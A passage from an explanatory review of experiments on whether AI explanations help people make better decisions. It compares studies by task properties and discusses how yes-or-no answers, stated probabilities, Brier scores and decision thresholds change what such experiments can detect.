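| Predicting reoffending (COMPAS) | 64% | 69% | 5 points | −4 points (probably smaller) |
| Classifying beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 2 points | −1 point |

This evidence is weak because the last three effects may all be zero and the experiments used different explanation techniques. The most informative comparison is between the hotel and beer reviews. In both tasks, people sorted short texts into two classes with the important words highlighted, but the highlighting added 10 points in one task and nothing in the other.

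The beer reviews come from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, which Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues released in 2020 and published in 2021. They had noticed that in earlier studies where explanations raised people's accuracy, the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it. They therefore picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so people would gain little by copying it. The study had 1,626 participants across three tasks.

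| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law-school admission questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Positive or negative? | Positive or negative? | Which of four answers is right? |
| Number of questions | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| People alone, in a pilot | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Explanations | Highlights from LIME or a researcher | Highlights from LIME or a researcher | Short arguments written by a researcher |

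The AI was RoBERTa, a 2019 model. Each group had about 100 people. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, of its two most likely answers, or of its answer plus the second most likely one only when the AI was less confident. On the review tasks, participants earned a bonus for scoring above 90%. They could not reach that score by copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time.

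On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either the AI alone or people alone, and explanations produced no significant further gain. On beer reviews, people scored 89% without an explanation and 88% when the AI explained its answer. The spread of scores implies a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so a gain of much more than 1 point is unlikely. This null result is far more precise than the one on Census, which did not rule out a gain of 7 points. However, the comparison group also saw the AI's confidence, which may have provided some of the same benefit as an explanation.

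Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI was no more accurate than the people it advised, the good and bad effects roughly cancelled out, as expected from the formula. The same experiment could turn out differently today because current language models answer law-school admission questions far more accurately than most people. The accuracy gap would be wide again, so an explanation that only persuaded people to accept the AI's answer would appear to help.

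### Which mistakes people and the AI have in common

Two tasks can have the same accuracy gap and still differ in how much people could gain from the AI. Suppose a person and an AI are each right on 84% of reviews. If they get the same reviews wrong, choosing between their answers cannot raise accuracy above 84%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.16 × 0.16, or about 2.6%, of reviews, so someone who picked the right answer whenever either had it would score about 97%.

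The beer and book reviews come close to a clean comparison of this kind, because the task, the type of model, the AI's accuracy and the highlighting method were the same. AI advice raised people's accuracy on book reviews by only 2.2% in relative terms, compared with 20.1% on the law-school questions. Bansal and colleagues found few book reviews that the AI got right and people struggled with, so its advice could add little. Participants apparently noticed this, since among those whose written comments the researchers analysed, 30% of people who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for law-school questions.

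When the AI was wrong, an explanation of its answer improved people's accuracy on those book reviews by 5%, but lowered it on beer reviews and law-school questions. The paper suggests that most of the AI's mistakes on books were obvious to most people, who then learnt to be wary of it. Yet its discussion says that people's errors were most closely correlated with the AI's on books, which is hard to reconcile with that suggestion.

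The improvement barely affected the overall score because the AI was wrong on only eight of the 50 book reviews. Doing 5% better on those eight adds less than 1 point to the overall score. The improvement could also change with a different selection of books, since it was measured on so few reviews.

### What people already know about the subject

People who know a topic can compare the model's reasons with their own knowledge. To test whether this matters, Wang and Yin (2021) ran the same experiment on two topics in *Are Explanations Helpful?*. In one, 782 participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 judged whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about the first topic.

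Each participant worked through 32 cases. They gave an initial answer, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer. A control group saw only the prediction. Four other groups also saw one of the following explanations:

- feature importance, which ranks the inputs the model relies on;
- feature contribution, which shows how each input affected this prediction;
- the most similar cases;
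- a counterfactual explanation.

Wang and Yin judged the explanations by whether they helped people understand the model better, recognise when it was uncertain and trust it more when it deserved trust. On the forest task, many of the explanations met none of these goals. On the reoffending task, feature contributions met more of them than the other techniques did. Even on that task, counterfactuals did not seem to help people trust the model more when it deserved trust, although researchers often regard them as close to how people explain things to each other. An extended version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, added a third experiment and a more complex type of model, and found a similar pattern.

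This result is the best direct support for the conjecture that explanations help only with "intuitive" data, but it is not a proper test, because counting how many goals a technique met on each task does not show that its effect differed between the tasks. The forest experiment was also smaller. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 112 people, compared with 156 for reoffending, so its estimates would be roughly 18% less precise. Lower precision would push the result in the reported direction, but it probably accounts for only part of the difference.

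The finding also fits poorly with the results on COMPAS, where anchors did not help people predict reoffending. Feature contributions may suit the task better than anchors. Alternatively, people may have come to understand the model better, or trusted it more sensibly, without becoming noticeably more accurate.

"Knowing about a subject" may mean several things. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues write that the intuition people weigh against an AI's advice comes from domain knowledge, experience with the task or pattern recognition. Someone who has never seen a spruce forest could learn some of the patterns after a few dozen cases with feedback, and a self-rating taken before the experiment would not measure that learning.

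### Cases unlike the training data

Researchers usually split a dataset at random, train the model on one part and test people on the other. The test cases then resemble the training cases, so the model performs better than it would in a court or bank, where it will be used on people who differ from everyone in its training data.

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) gave participants some cases that resembled the model's training data and some that did not. Researchers can create unfamiliar cases by, for example, training a model only on older defendants and then testing it on younger ones. Two of the study's three datasets, COMPAS and ICPSR, contained criminal records and were about reoffending. The third, BIOS, contained short biographies from which participants guessed a person's profession.

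On familiar cases, people with AI advice tended to do worse than the AI alone in all three datasets. On unfamiliar cases the difference was smaller, and in the reoffending tasks people occasionally did slightly better than the AI. A model becomes less accurate on cases unlike its training data, which would narrow the difference even if people did no better.

Liu and colleagues also checked how often people agreed with the AI when it was wrong. In the reoffending tasks, people did so less often on unfamiliar cases, which suggests that they could spot some of its mistakes. But they also agreed with the AI less often overall on those cases, so part of the drop may be due to general scepticism.

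In the professions task, by contrast, people agreed with the AI more on unfamiliar biographies than on familiar ones. Guessing a profession from a biography is fairly easy, and participants apparently preferred their own guesses to the AI's, even where the AI was reliable. The effect of unfamiliar cases therefore did not generalise from one task to another, even within a single study.

These results concern AI advice as a whole, so they don't show whether explanations help more on familiar or unfamiliar cases. The earlier formula gives a reason to expect a difference. If a model's accuracy drops from 80% to 65% on new cases and people alone are right 65% of the time, deferring to the model on an extra 10% of cases raises accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on familiar cases and doesn't change it on new ones. A persuasive explanation could therefore improve accuracy in a test on a random sample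 but not in practice, where cases may be unfamiliar.

Liu and colleagues tested one type of explanation, an interactive display that let people change an input and see how the AI's prediction changed. It did not make them more accurate, although those using it for the reoffending tasks were more likely to call the AI's help useful. They were also more likely to name demographic features such as age and race as important, and less likely to identify the inputs that mattered most statistically. When they disagreed with the AI, they made more mistakes. Reoffending is the subject on which Wang and Yin's participants felt knowledgeable, so these results suggest that people may bring prejudice as well as knowledge to a familiar subject.

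### Whether a picture reveals the model's strategy

How much a saliency map helps people predict an image model's answers depends a lot on which features the model has learnt to use. If a model distinguishes wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a map that highlights the snow makes this obvious, and anyone can then predict that the model will mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf. If another model distinguishes two species of sparrow by the beak, the map highlights the beak in every picture but does not show whether the model is using the beak's length, colour or curve. People who cannot see the difference for themselves learn almost nothing from that map.

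*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) compared feature attribution methods across three realistic scenarios in experiments with 1,150 participants. How much a given method helped people understand the AI varied widely between scenarios. Colin and colleagues concluded that refining these methods would not be enough and that people need qualitatively different kinds of information. This fits the sparrow example, where a sharper map of the beak would be no more useful than a blurred one.

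These experiments measured understanding, whereas *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* studied decisions. Its participants chose which mushrooms to pick with help from an image classifier, and each group saw either saliency maps, similar examples or concept explanations. Similar examples improved decisions the most overall, perhaps because people can compare two photographs of mushrooms without knowing anything about the model.

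The effects also differed from one mushroom to another. Explanations seemed most effective when they revealed a reason to doubt a particular classification, for instance when the supposedly similar mushrooms looked nothing like the one being classified. The same technique would therefore look good on a dataset with many such cases and useless on a dataset from the same forest with few of them. An apparent difference between datasets may be due to which cases the researchers happened to include.

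### Whether people can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory that would account for many of these results. They argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's prediction. An accurate account of how the model reasoned does not help if the person still cannot tell whether the answer is right. In their view, most tasks do not allow easy verification with any explanation technique, which is why explanations so rarely help people and AI together do better than either alone.

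Whether an explanation lets people check an AI's answer depends on the task. If an AI says that a maze has an exit on the left and highlights the route, anyone can check whether the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. They don't need to know how the AI found it. If an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend because of three earlier offences, the defendant may well have committed them, but that doesn't confirm the prediction, because many people with three earlier offences never reoffend.

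The studies that *In Search of Verifiability* sorts by this criterion include predictions about share prices, loans, incomes and reoffending. The outcome in such tasks is a fact about the world that people cannot establish by studying the screen. Liu and colleagues draw a related distinction between "discovering" tasks, where an outside event such as a later arrest determines the right answer, and "emulating" tasks, where human judgement does. A person can usually check an emulating task by doing it, for example by reading a beer review to decide whether it is positive.

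Yet explanations did not help with the beer reviews, so being able to check an answer is not enough. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that effort also matters, because people weigh it up and use an explanation when checking the answer takes less effort than solving the task.

In an invented example, a right answer earns 10 cents, the AI is right 80% of the time, and participants value their time at 0.2 cents a second. In a maze, tracing a highlighted route takes 5 seconds and reliably shows whether the AI is right. Solving the maze takes 60 seconds if it is hard and 5 seconds if it is easy. To predict reoffending, participants can study the profile, which takes 15 seconds and gives the right answer 60% of the time, or check the stated risk factor, which takes 2 seconds and catches no errors. The table gives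 average earnings in cents, minus the cost of the time.

| Strategy | Hard maze | Easy maze | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ignore the AI and solve the task | 10 − 12 = −2 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Check the explanation | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8 − 0.4 = 7.6 |

On the hard maze, checking the AI's answer is not worth the time without the explanation, but it is the best strategy with it. On the easy maze, the explanation adds nothing because people can solve the maze as quickly as they can check the answer. When predicting reoffending, a sensible participant skips the explanation and accepts the AI's answer. Overreliance is a reasonable response to this task, and encouraging participants to think harder would not make the risk factor more informative.

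Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated AI that helped people find the way out of mazes. They varied how hard the mazes were and how hard the explanations were to follow, and both affected overreliance. When the mazes were hard and the explanation made checking easy, people followed wrong advice less often than when they saw only the prediction. This is one of the few demonstrations that explanations can reduce overreliance. Because the task stayed the same throughout, it is also better evidence about the cause than a comparison between datasets could be.

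The cost account also fits the text experiments. People took about 17 seconds to judge a beer review, so highlighting could save little effort, as with the easy mazes. The law-school questions took about a minute each, but the explanations were arguments that people had to think through. Of the participants who mentioned using explanations, 17% on the review tasks said they used them to check the AI's reasoning, compared with 2% on the law-school questions. Bansal and colleagues suggest that checking took more effort on the harder task.

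Fok and Weld's claim is too strong if "useful" means any gain in accuracy. Nobody can verify that a hotel review is fake by looking at a highlighted word, but highlighting still raised accuracy by 10 points, mostly because people deferred more to a good model. The claim is more plausible for the goal in their title, which is to beat both people and the AI. Participants in the hotel experiment remained well below the AI's accuracy, and deference alone could not have made them more accurate than the AI.

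Fok and Weld also separate two ways of judging reliance. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the AI was right in that case, and strategy-graded reliance on whether following it was a good policy. Someone who accepts an 80% accurate prediction about reoffending that proves wrong has failed by the outcome standard but may have done nothing wrong by the strategy standard. Most experiments on overreliance grade by outcome, but grading by strategy seems fairer for tasks that nobody can verify, since participants have no way to meet the outcome standard.

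### Carrying an explanation over to a second task

People who have learned how one AI model works may assume that another works the same way. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) studied this in *Transferable XAI*, using neural networks that estimated a patient's risk of diabetes and of heart disease from the same six inputs, including age, body mass index and average blood sugar. The explanation gave each input a weight. Some inputs mattered about equally for both diseases, but age mattered 1.6 times as much for heart disease as for diabetes. Blood sugar's effect was 5.1 times smaller for heart disease than for diabetes, and in the opposite direction.

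Sixteen students thought aloud as they estimated what the models would predict on two tasks. Students who had an explanation for only one task understood that task well, then tended to apply its weights to the other. One described doing the arithmetic for the second task with the weights from the first. In a similar study with 14 students, the two models had partly different inputs. One student copied the weights across even for inputs that the models did not share, and another adjusted them by about 10%.

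The resulting errors can be large. Suppose each unit of blood sugar above the average adds 5.1 points to the predicted risk of diabetes but takes 1 point off the predicted risk of heart disease. For a patient 2 units above average, someone who reuses the diabetes weight will add 10.2 points to the heart disease estimate, while the model subtracts 2. Their estimate will be 12.2 points higher than the model's, and they may feel confident in it because the explanation they learnt was correct for diabetes.

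The same paper reports larger experiments, with 400 people for tasks such as those on the two diseases and 222 for models with different inputs. The team compared separate explanations with a version that showed how each weight changed from one model to the other. In general, people who saw the changes understood the second model best. However, some of the students preferred separate explanations because they were simpler, and participants in the larger experiments did not rate the version showing changes as more helpful on the health tasks.

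The evidence for carry-over is mostly descriptive, drawn from what a few students said and did. Those without a second explanation had little else to go on, so it was understandable that they reused the first. Participants in all four studies had to predict the AI's output, not whether a patient was ill, so whether carry-over leads to worse medical decisions is still an open question. Carry-over is nonetheless a good reason to be careful with experiments that give the same people two datasets in a row, since an explanation effect on the second may partly reflect what they learnt on the first.

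### Which properties researchers have varied alone

Of these properties, only the effort of checking has been varied in an experiment that kept the task and the model's accuracy the same. Where the other properties varied, other things differed too.

| Property | Comparison | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | Hotel reviews against beer reviews | Question, model, and whether the comparison group saw the AI's confidence |
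| Shared mistakes | Beer reviews against book reviews | Subject of the reviews |
| Prior knowledge | Reoffending against forest type | Inputs, model and participants |
| Unfamiliar cases | Familiar against unfamiliar cases in the same dataset | AI accuracy and the mix of cases |
| Visible strategy | Three image scenarios | Pictures and what the model had learnt |
| Cost of checking | Mazes and explanations of varying difficulty | Little, by design |

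The accuracy gap would be the easiest to isolate. A study could use Bansal and colleagues' method of choosing reviews to build one set of beer reviews on which the AI is right 70% of the time and another on which it is right 95% of the time, while keeping the question and highlighting the same. Each set would need its own group of participants working without the AI to measure the actual gap.

Prior knowledge is harder to isolate, because people who already know a subject differ from those who don't in other ways. Researchers could instead teach half of the participants in a forest experiment where spruce and fir grow, while the other half spent the same twenty minutes on something unrelated. Everyone would then judge the same cases with the same explanations. If the explanations helped only the first half, that would be much stronger evidence that familiarity was the cause than a comparison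 between a forest task and a criminal-records task.

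## Choosing an answer versus giving a probability

Alufaisan and colleagues suggested that the effect of explanations might depend on the kind of answer people have to give, as well as on the explanation technique and the dataset. Their participants chose between two options, whereas a lender setting an interest rate needs to estimate a probability. Being asked for a probability may lead people to use an explanation differently. Even if people form the same beliefs either way, a change in those beliefs may show up in one format but not the other.

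### One change of belief, two results

Suppose a loan officer thinks an applicant has a 55% chance of defaulting, and an explanation raises this estimate to 80%, which is the true rate among applicants of this kind. If the officer has to say whether such applicants will default, they will answer "yes" with or without the explanation and be right 80% of the time, so measuring accuracy would not show that the explanation improved the estimate.

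If the officer states a probability instead, researchers can calculate a Brier score. This is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the applicant defaults and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. When someone states a probability *q* for cases with a true rate of *r*, the expected score is

*r*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *r*)*q*² = (*q* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*)

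On the right, (*q* − *r*)² is the squared distance between the stated probability and the true rate. The rest comes from chance, and no forecast can reduce it. The officer's estimate was off by 0.25 and now matches the true rate, so the expected score improves by 0.25², or 0.0625.

| True rate | Belief | Accuracy | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.55 → 0.80 | 80% → 80% | 0.2225 → 0.1600 (better by 0.0625) |
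| 0.52 | 0.48 → 0.52 | 48% → 52% | 0.2512 → 0.2496 (better by 0.0016) |
| 0.60 | 0.40 → 0.90 | 40% → 60% | 0.2800 → 0.3300 (worse by 0.0500) |

In the second row, the officer's belief moves by only 0.04 but crosses 50%, so their answer changes from "no" to "yes". Accuracy rises by 4 percentage points, while the Brier score hardly changes. In the third row, the explanation leads the officer to the better answer but leaves them far too sure of it, so accuracy rises by 20 points and the Brier score gets worse. An explanation that makes people overconfident could therefore look very good in an experiment that asks for an answer and harmful in one that asks for a probability, even with the same people and cases.

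A gain of 4 points and one of 0.0016 are equally hard to detect, even though the first looks larger. If everyone held exactly these beliefs and each judgement concerned a new case, an experiment would need about 2,450 judgements per group for an 80% chance of detecting the change in the second row with either measure. About 120 per group would be enough to detect the change in the first row with the Brier score, but no number of yes-or-no answers would reveal that change.

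Researchers see only whether each applicant defaulted, not the true default rate. They can still compare two groups that judge the same cases, because the part of the Brier score that comes from chance is the same for both. The difference between the groups' scores therefore estimates the difference in their squared distance from the true rates, as *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) explains for models that assess consumer complaints.

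A good Brier score requires telling high-risk cases from low-risk ones as well as calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the event happens. If 30% of applicants default, someone who says "30%" for every applicant is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish safe applicants from risky ones.

Alufaisan and colleagues described their participants' confidence as fairly well calibrated because people were right more often when they felt more confident (a within-person correlation of 0.48). But a confidence rating of 4 out of 5 does not correspond to any particular probability, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether people were overconfident. Explanations had no significant effect on average confidence, but they might still have made people surer of their right answers and less sure of their wrong ones. That would improve people's beliefs without necessarily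 changing their accuracy or average confidence.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

Accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so the best policy is to answer "yes" whenever the probability is above 50%. Unequal costs move this threshold. If a false alarm costs *F* and a miss costs *M*, acting is worthwhile when *q* × *M* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *F*, which means when

*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

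In the earlier patient example, where a miss was ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold was 1/11, or about 9%.

The threshold is simpler in units that make the two costs add up to 1. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* uses such units for the decision to escalate a complaint. An unnecessary escalation costs *c* and a missed case costs 1 − *c*, so the threshold is *c*. The next table applies these costs to the loan officer, who "acts" by rejecting the applicant.

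| Belief (true rate) | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 → 0.80 (0.80) | No change | Saves 0.10 |
| 0.48 → 0.52 (0.52) | Saves 0.02 | No change |
| 0.40 → 0.90 (0.60) | Saves 0.10 | Loses 0.10 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the first explanation is useful and the second is useless, the reverse of how they looked when judged by accuracy. The third makes a lender better off if both kinds of error cost the same, but leads a lender with a threshold of 0.7 to reject applicants who were worth accepting.

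The Brier score combines the results for all thresholds. If a thousand lenders act on the officer's estimate, with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, a rise in the estimate from 0.55 to 0.80 changes the decision only for those with thresholds between those values. Each of them saves 0.80 minus their threshold. The average saving across all thousand lenders is 0.03125, half the improvement in the Brier score. The same relation holds for any change of belief.

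Accuracy therefore measures how useful an estimate is to someone for whom both kinds of error are equally bad, while the Brier score averages over all decision thresholds, including ones no real lender would use. If researchers know how bad each kind of error is in a particular decision, weighting errors accordingly is better than using either measure.

### Rewriting a payoff as a score for probabilities

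People have no reason to state their true beliefs if another answer would earn more. Suppose researchers charge participants the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 80% would expect to lose 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.32, by saying "80%", but 0.20 by saying "100%". The rule encourages exaggeration, which researchers would mistake for overconfidence.

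Under a proper scoring rule, people get the best expected score by stating their true belief. The Brier score is proper because (*q* − *r*)² is smallest when *q* equals *r*.

Guo and colleagues show in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that researchers can turn any payoff into a proper scoring rule. The person states a probability, the rule selects the action that would be best if that probability were correct, and the person receives that action's payoff. In their radiology example, if not ordering a biopsy scores 0.3, the rule selects a biopsy only when the stated probability is above 0.3 and gives these scores.

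| Stated probability | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Below 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Under this rule, a doctor who believes the chance of disease is 40% has an expected score of 0.4 for reporting 40%, 0.3 for reporting 20% and 0.4 for reporting 90%. No report has a higher expected score than the honest one, but a dishonest report can match it. The Brier score is stricter because any report that differs from the doctor's belief gives a worse expected score.

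Researchers can choose the form of the answer separately from the way they score it. They can use a stated probability to work out which choice the person should make at any threshold, but they cannot recover the probability from a choice. Assuming the person chose consistently, a "yes" shows only that their belief was above the threshold.

### Testing a claim at many thresholds

Often nobody knows the exact costs. Guo and colleagues give the example of doctors who penalise a missed diagnosis differently in younger and older patients. They recommend testing over a family of simple scoring rules, each with a "kink" μ at the probability where the best action changes. At μ = 0.5, the rule is ordinary accuracy. At μ = 0.2, the scores are:

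- 1 for a correct "yes" and 0 for a miss;
- 0.625 for a correct "no" and 0.375 for a false alarm.

A miss therefore loses 1 point and a false alarm 0.25, so misses are four times as costly.

For questions with two possible outcomes, these rules are enough to cover every decision problem. Guo and colleagues cite a theorem by Hu and Wu which implies that if an ideal agent does at least as well with one signal as with another at every kink, the same is true for any decision and any payoff. They also propose a worst-case measure, which is the smallest value that the features of the cases have at any kink.

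Across all possible thresholds, that smallest value is always zero. At a threshold of 0, a false alarm carries no penalty, so an ideal agent acts every time and gains nothing from knowing more. The measure is useful only if researchers restrict it to plausible thresholds, such as those between 10% and 60%. Comparisons between two signals do not have this problem, because a tie at one extreme does not hide a difference at other thresholds.

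Researchers can apply the same idea to people by collecting probabilities and calculating the explanation's effect at each plausible threshold. If the effect were positive at all of them, the claim that explanations help would not depend on one way of scoring. The claim would fail this test for the overconfident loan officer, because the explanation helped at a threshold of 0.5 and hurt at 0.7. The theorem covers only ideal agents, and the test assumes that people would act on the probabilities they state.

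### What recidivism estimates show about the formats

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) changed the response format of an earlier experiment. Dressel and Farid had shown 400 online workers short descriptions of defendants from the COMPAS data and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. Lin and colleagues instead asked for a probability, which participants gave by choosing one of six ranges, such as 1 to 16%, and then one of five values within it. None of the 30 possible values was exactly 50%, so the team could convert every answer into a "yes" or "no".

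Participants in both experiments worked without AI advice, so neither experiment measured the effect of explanations. But comparing them can help show whether asking for a probability changes the underlying judgement. Dressel and Farid's participants were right 62% of the time. In the experiment with probabilities, the answers converted from probabilities were right 62% of the time without feedback, and 64% over the last ten questions with feedback. In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, the unaided COMPAS group made simple choices and averaged 63.7%.

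This agreement suggests that the format made little difference to unaided accuracy on COMPAS. However, the comparison was not randomised, and the experiments took place at different times and differed in other ways. People might also respond differently to an explanation in the two formats, even if they judge a profile on its own in the same way.

Accuracy can fail to reflect better risk estimates, as two other datasets in the study show. They contained ten extra risk factors for each offender, such as employment and substance use. When Lin and colleagues gave this information to a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, it became better at ranking people by risk but hardly more accurate. Very few offenders had an estimated risk above 50%, so the best answer was nearly always "no", with or without the extra information. Similarly, better information raised the loan officer's belief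 from 0.55 to 0.80 without changing the choice.

The team measured ranking by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. People given the extra facts improved little or not at all on this measure either. The model and the people would have looked alike if the team had measured only accuracy, although only the model had learnt something useful. In one dataset of people on probation, the half whom participants rated riskiest included 58% of those who later went back to prison, barely more than a random half would, while the half the model rated riskiest included 80%.

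People can also become much more accurate by raising or lowering their estimates overall, without getting better at telling who is riskier. Only 11% of defendants in the COMPAS data were arrested for a violent crime within two years. When participants predicted this outcome, their estimates, converted to yes-or-no answers, were right 60% of the time without feedback and 83% over the last ten questions with it. Lin and colleagues found that feedback made people less likely to predict that someone would reoffend, which can by itself raise accuracy a lot when so few defendants are arrested. Someone who answered "no" for every defendant would have been right 89% of the time, as often as the statistical models.

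An explanation could work the same way. If it happened to lower everyone's estimates on a dataset where people overestimate risk, accuracy would rise and the AUC would stay the same.

### Explanations and stated probabilities

Green and Chen combined probability answers with explanations in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). 1,156 online workers estimated the chance that a defendant released before trial would miss court or be arrested again, and 732 estimated the chance that a borrower would default. Each person judged 40 cases on a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. The advice was a risk estimate from gradient boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees.

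One group had no advice, another saw only the model's estimate, and a third saw the estimate and an explanation listing the features that had noticeably raised or lowered it. The other three groups started from the model's estimate as a default, gave their own estimate before seeing the model's, or learned the true outcome after each case.

Every form of advice except the one with feedback reliably improved predictions compared with no advice. In both settings, people did best when they first made their own estimate. Alufaisan and colleagues list the experiment among those that found no benefit from adding explanations to the prediction.

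Because Green and Chen used probabilities, this result covers effects that a null result on accuracy would not. An explanation that moved estimates from 55% towards a true rate of 80% could have improved the score without changing any choices. But the scale was too coarse to record some changes that would show up in yes-or-no answers. Someone whose belief moved from 48% to 52% would have had to answer "50%" both times.

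Green and Chen could also measure partial reliance on the model, much as the weight of advice does. Someone who moves from 30% to 40% after seeing the model's estimate of 60% has moved a third of the way towards it, but would appear to have ignored it if the study recorded only yes-or-no answers.

There was little room to improve scores in this task. Green and Chen subtract the Brier score from 1, so higher scores are better. Participants in the pretrial setting averaged 0.768 across all conditions, and the model scored 0.803. About 32% of the defendants violated the terms of their release, so someone who answered "30%" for every defendant would have scored about 0.781 (calculated from the published figures). Participants did worse than that on average, although most of them had the model's advice.

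The payments may be part of the reason. Participants received a fixed $2 plus a bonus of up to $2 in proportion to their score. The average score was worth a bonus of about $1.54. Copying the model would have earned a bonus of about $1.61, and answering "30%" every time about $1.56. Under a proper scoring rule, people expect to score highest by reporting the probability they believe, but the rule can still leave them with almost no financial reason to study a case or read an explanation carefully.

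*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) also scored people's estimates with the Brier score, so lower scores in the table are better. Evaluative AI gives people evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation.

| What participants saw | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 |
| No AI output | 0.200 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 |
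| Evaluative AI | 0.230 |

People who saw evidence alongside the recommendation scored 0.028 worse than those who saw only the recommendation. However, the five groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.154), and individual scores varied by about 0.1. An experiment would need roughly 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The result does not support the idea that explanations work better when people give estimates, but it is too uncertain to show that explanations do harm.

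A logistic regression scored 0.178 on the same task, slightly worse than the people who had only its recommendation. A group giving yes-or-no answers can beat the AI only by successfully overruling it in some cases, but people giving probabilities can also beat it by following its recommendations and choosing better levels of certainty.

### What people answer first

In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people gave a price, which, like a probability, can record a partial change in judgement. The experiments could therefore detect that people who saw the model's coefficients corrected its price for an unusual flat less than others did. If participants had instead been asked whether the flat was worth more than a certain amount, this difference would have appeared only among people whose estimates fell on opposite sides of that amount.

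In four experiments with 3,800 participants, the harm from showing people the model's coefficients depended on what they did before giving their final price. In the first two, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own price. In the third, they priced all 12 flats before learning there was a model, and revised their prices later. In the fourth, they didn't guess the model's prediction and only said how confident they were in the model before giving a price.

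A rough conversion of the published test statistics, for the flat that appeared in all four experiments, shows how different the third was.

| Experiment | Task before the final price | Harm from visible coefficients, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guess the model's prediction | 0.2 |
| 2 (lower prices) | Guess the model's prediction | 0.3 |
| 3 | Estimate the price unaided | About 0 |
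| 4 | Rate confidence in the model | 0.4 |

The third estimate has a margin of error of about 0.14, so its difference from the other three combined is unlikely to be due to chance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who price a flat themselves are more likely to notice oddities, such as three bathrooms and one bedroom. People who start with the model's coefficients may be too busy with the numbers to notice them.

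The fourth experiment supports this account. Some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual layout, and among them, people who saw the coefficients did not differ significantly from people who did not. But the third experiment also had only three practice flats, compared with ten in the first two, and participants were not randomly assigned to experiments. The order of the questions is therefore likely to have caused the difference, but this is not proven.

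An explanation can influence an answer that is supposed to come before the advice. In a pilot for the third experiment, people estimated each flat's price, saw the model's prediction and moved on to the next flat. Those who could see the coefficients of the two-input model soon gave first estimates closer to the predictions they had not yet seen. They had probably learned its rule of $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The weight of advice would have understated the model's influence on them, because their first estimates already used its rule. Collecting all the first estimates before mentioning the model solved the problem.

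These experiments do not show whether visible coefficients would have the same effect on a yes-or-no decision. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ for other tasks, including classification.

### Separating the format from everything else

None of these studies randomly assigned people to a response format while keeping the explanation and dataset the same. Their datasets also differed, so comparing their results cannot separate the effect of the format from the effect of the data. A pooled analysis that classifies studies by type of output has the same problem.

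A direct test could use the Census profiles, with the same model and anchors for everyone who sees an explanation. Researchers would randomly assign half the participants to answer "yes" or "no" and half to state a probability, then randomly show explanations to some people in each half, making four groups. They would convert the probabilities to "yes" or "no" using a 50% cutoff and compare how much explanations changed accuracy in each format. They would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4 points between the two effects, if accuracy varied between people as much as it did in the original experiment.

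If explanations affected accuracy equally in both formats, the format would probably matter mainly for what researchers can measure. They could then collect probabilities and calculate the results for any threshold. If explanations helped only the people who stated probabilities, the format would be changing how people used the explanations, and a bank could not assume that explanations would help its officers approve or reject applications.

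## Showing the AI's own uncertainty

An AI can report a probability even when the person using it has to give a yes-or-no answer. For example, a loan officer who has to approve or reject an applicant can see that a model puts the risk of default at 62%. In the Census and COMPAS experiment, the model and the participants both answered "yes" or "no", so the participants never learned whether the model was nearly certain or close to guessing.

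A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer being correct. If a model is right nine times out of ten when it displays 90%, people can use that number without understanding the model's reasoning. Guo and colleagues recommend this kind of information for people who cannot judge that reasoning.

### Adding uncertainty to a prediction

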